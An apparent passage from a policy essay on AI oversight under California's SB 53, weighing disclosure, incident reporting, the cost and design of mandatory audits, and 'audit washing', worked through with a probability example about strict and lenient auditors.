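Readers of an AI developer's safety framework under SB 53 are in a weaker position. A customer who dislikes the framework can buy another model, but a biological attack could harm people who aren't customers of any developer. Even an expert can't tell from the framework whether the developer follows it. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't solve this, because many important details are legitimately confidential.

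Disclosure works better if it lets outsiders run their own tests. Anyone can search a public archive of adverts, as researchers and the European Commission did with X's, or try to get past the filter on a public chatbot. Outsiders can't search approval records or test internal models in the same way.

A regulation could also require companies to report incidents to a regulator. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI wants mandatory incident reporting combined with the power to investigate serious cases, because voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" (LawAI). A regulator can do more with a report than the public can, but the regulator depends on the company to notice the incident.

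### Objections to mandatory audits

The most common objection to mandatory audits is their cost. Evidence from US financial reporting supports this objection for small companies, because complying with the rules on controls roughly doubled their audit fees. The objection is weak for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs up to $600,000, which is at most 0.12 percent of revenue for a developer above SB 53's threshold of $500 million. For a company with revenue of $20 million, $600,000 would be 3 percent. A regulator could check a random sample of these smaller companies at public expense and require audits only of those whose products affect many people.

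A law that named today's tests would become outdated, but a law can instead require audits and let a regulator update the criteria. This would address critics' further concern that a mandate would fix standards before anyone knows what works. The PCAOB, for example, replaced its first standard for auditing financial controls after three years because it had proved too expensive. Waiting for the technology to settle can leave systems already in use without guidance. The US bank regulators kept their 2011 guidance for 15 years and then excluded generative AI from its replacement, when many banks were already using it.

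A bad audit can be worse than none if people trust it, a problem known as audit washing. Suppose 80 percent of developers have sound controls. A strict auditor passes 95 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the others, so a developer that passes has a 95 percent chance of being sound:

(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95

If 80 percent of developers are sound, and a lenient auditor passes all of them and 90 percent of the others, a pass raises the chance that a developer is sound only from 80 to about 82 percent. A customer who can't tell this auditor from a stricter one may trust an unsound developer far too much.

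Audit washing happens, as the old pollution audits in Gujarat and the certificates for PIP's implants show. But Gujarat's reform shows that governments can reduce it. A mandate without similar checks on auditors could do more harm than good.

The shortage of experts is the hardest objection to answer, and it applies to public inspectors as well. The federal government cut its cybersecurity workforce substantially in the 18 months before it began testing frontier models. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough expertise. AISI shows, however, that a government can build a capable team, at least for testing models. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so one well-funded institute with legal access could inspect all of them. Mandatory private audits of those companies might then add little. A single institute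 could not inspect thousands of hiring tools and medical products, so private auditors will probably have to do much of that work.
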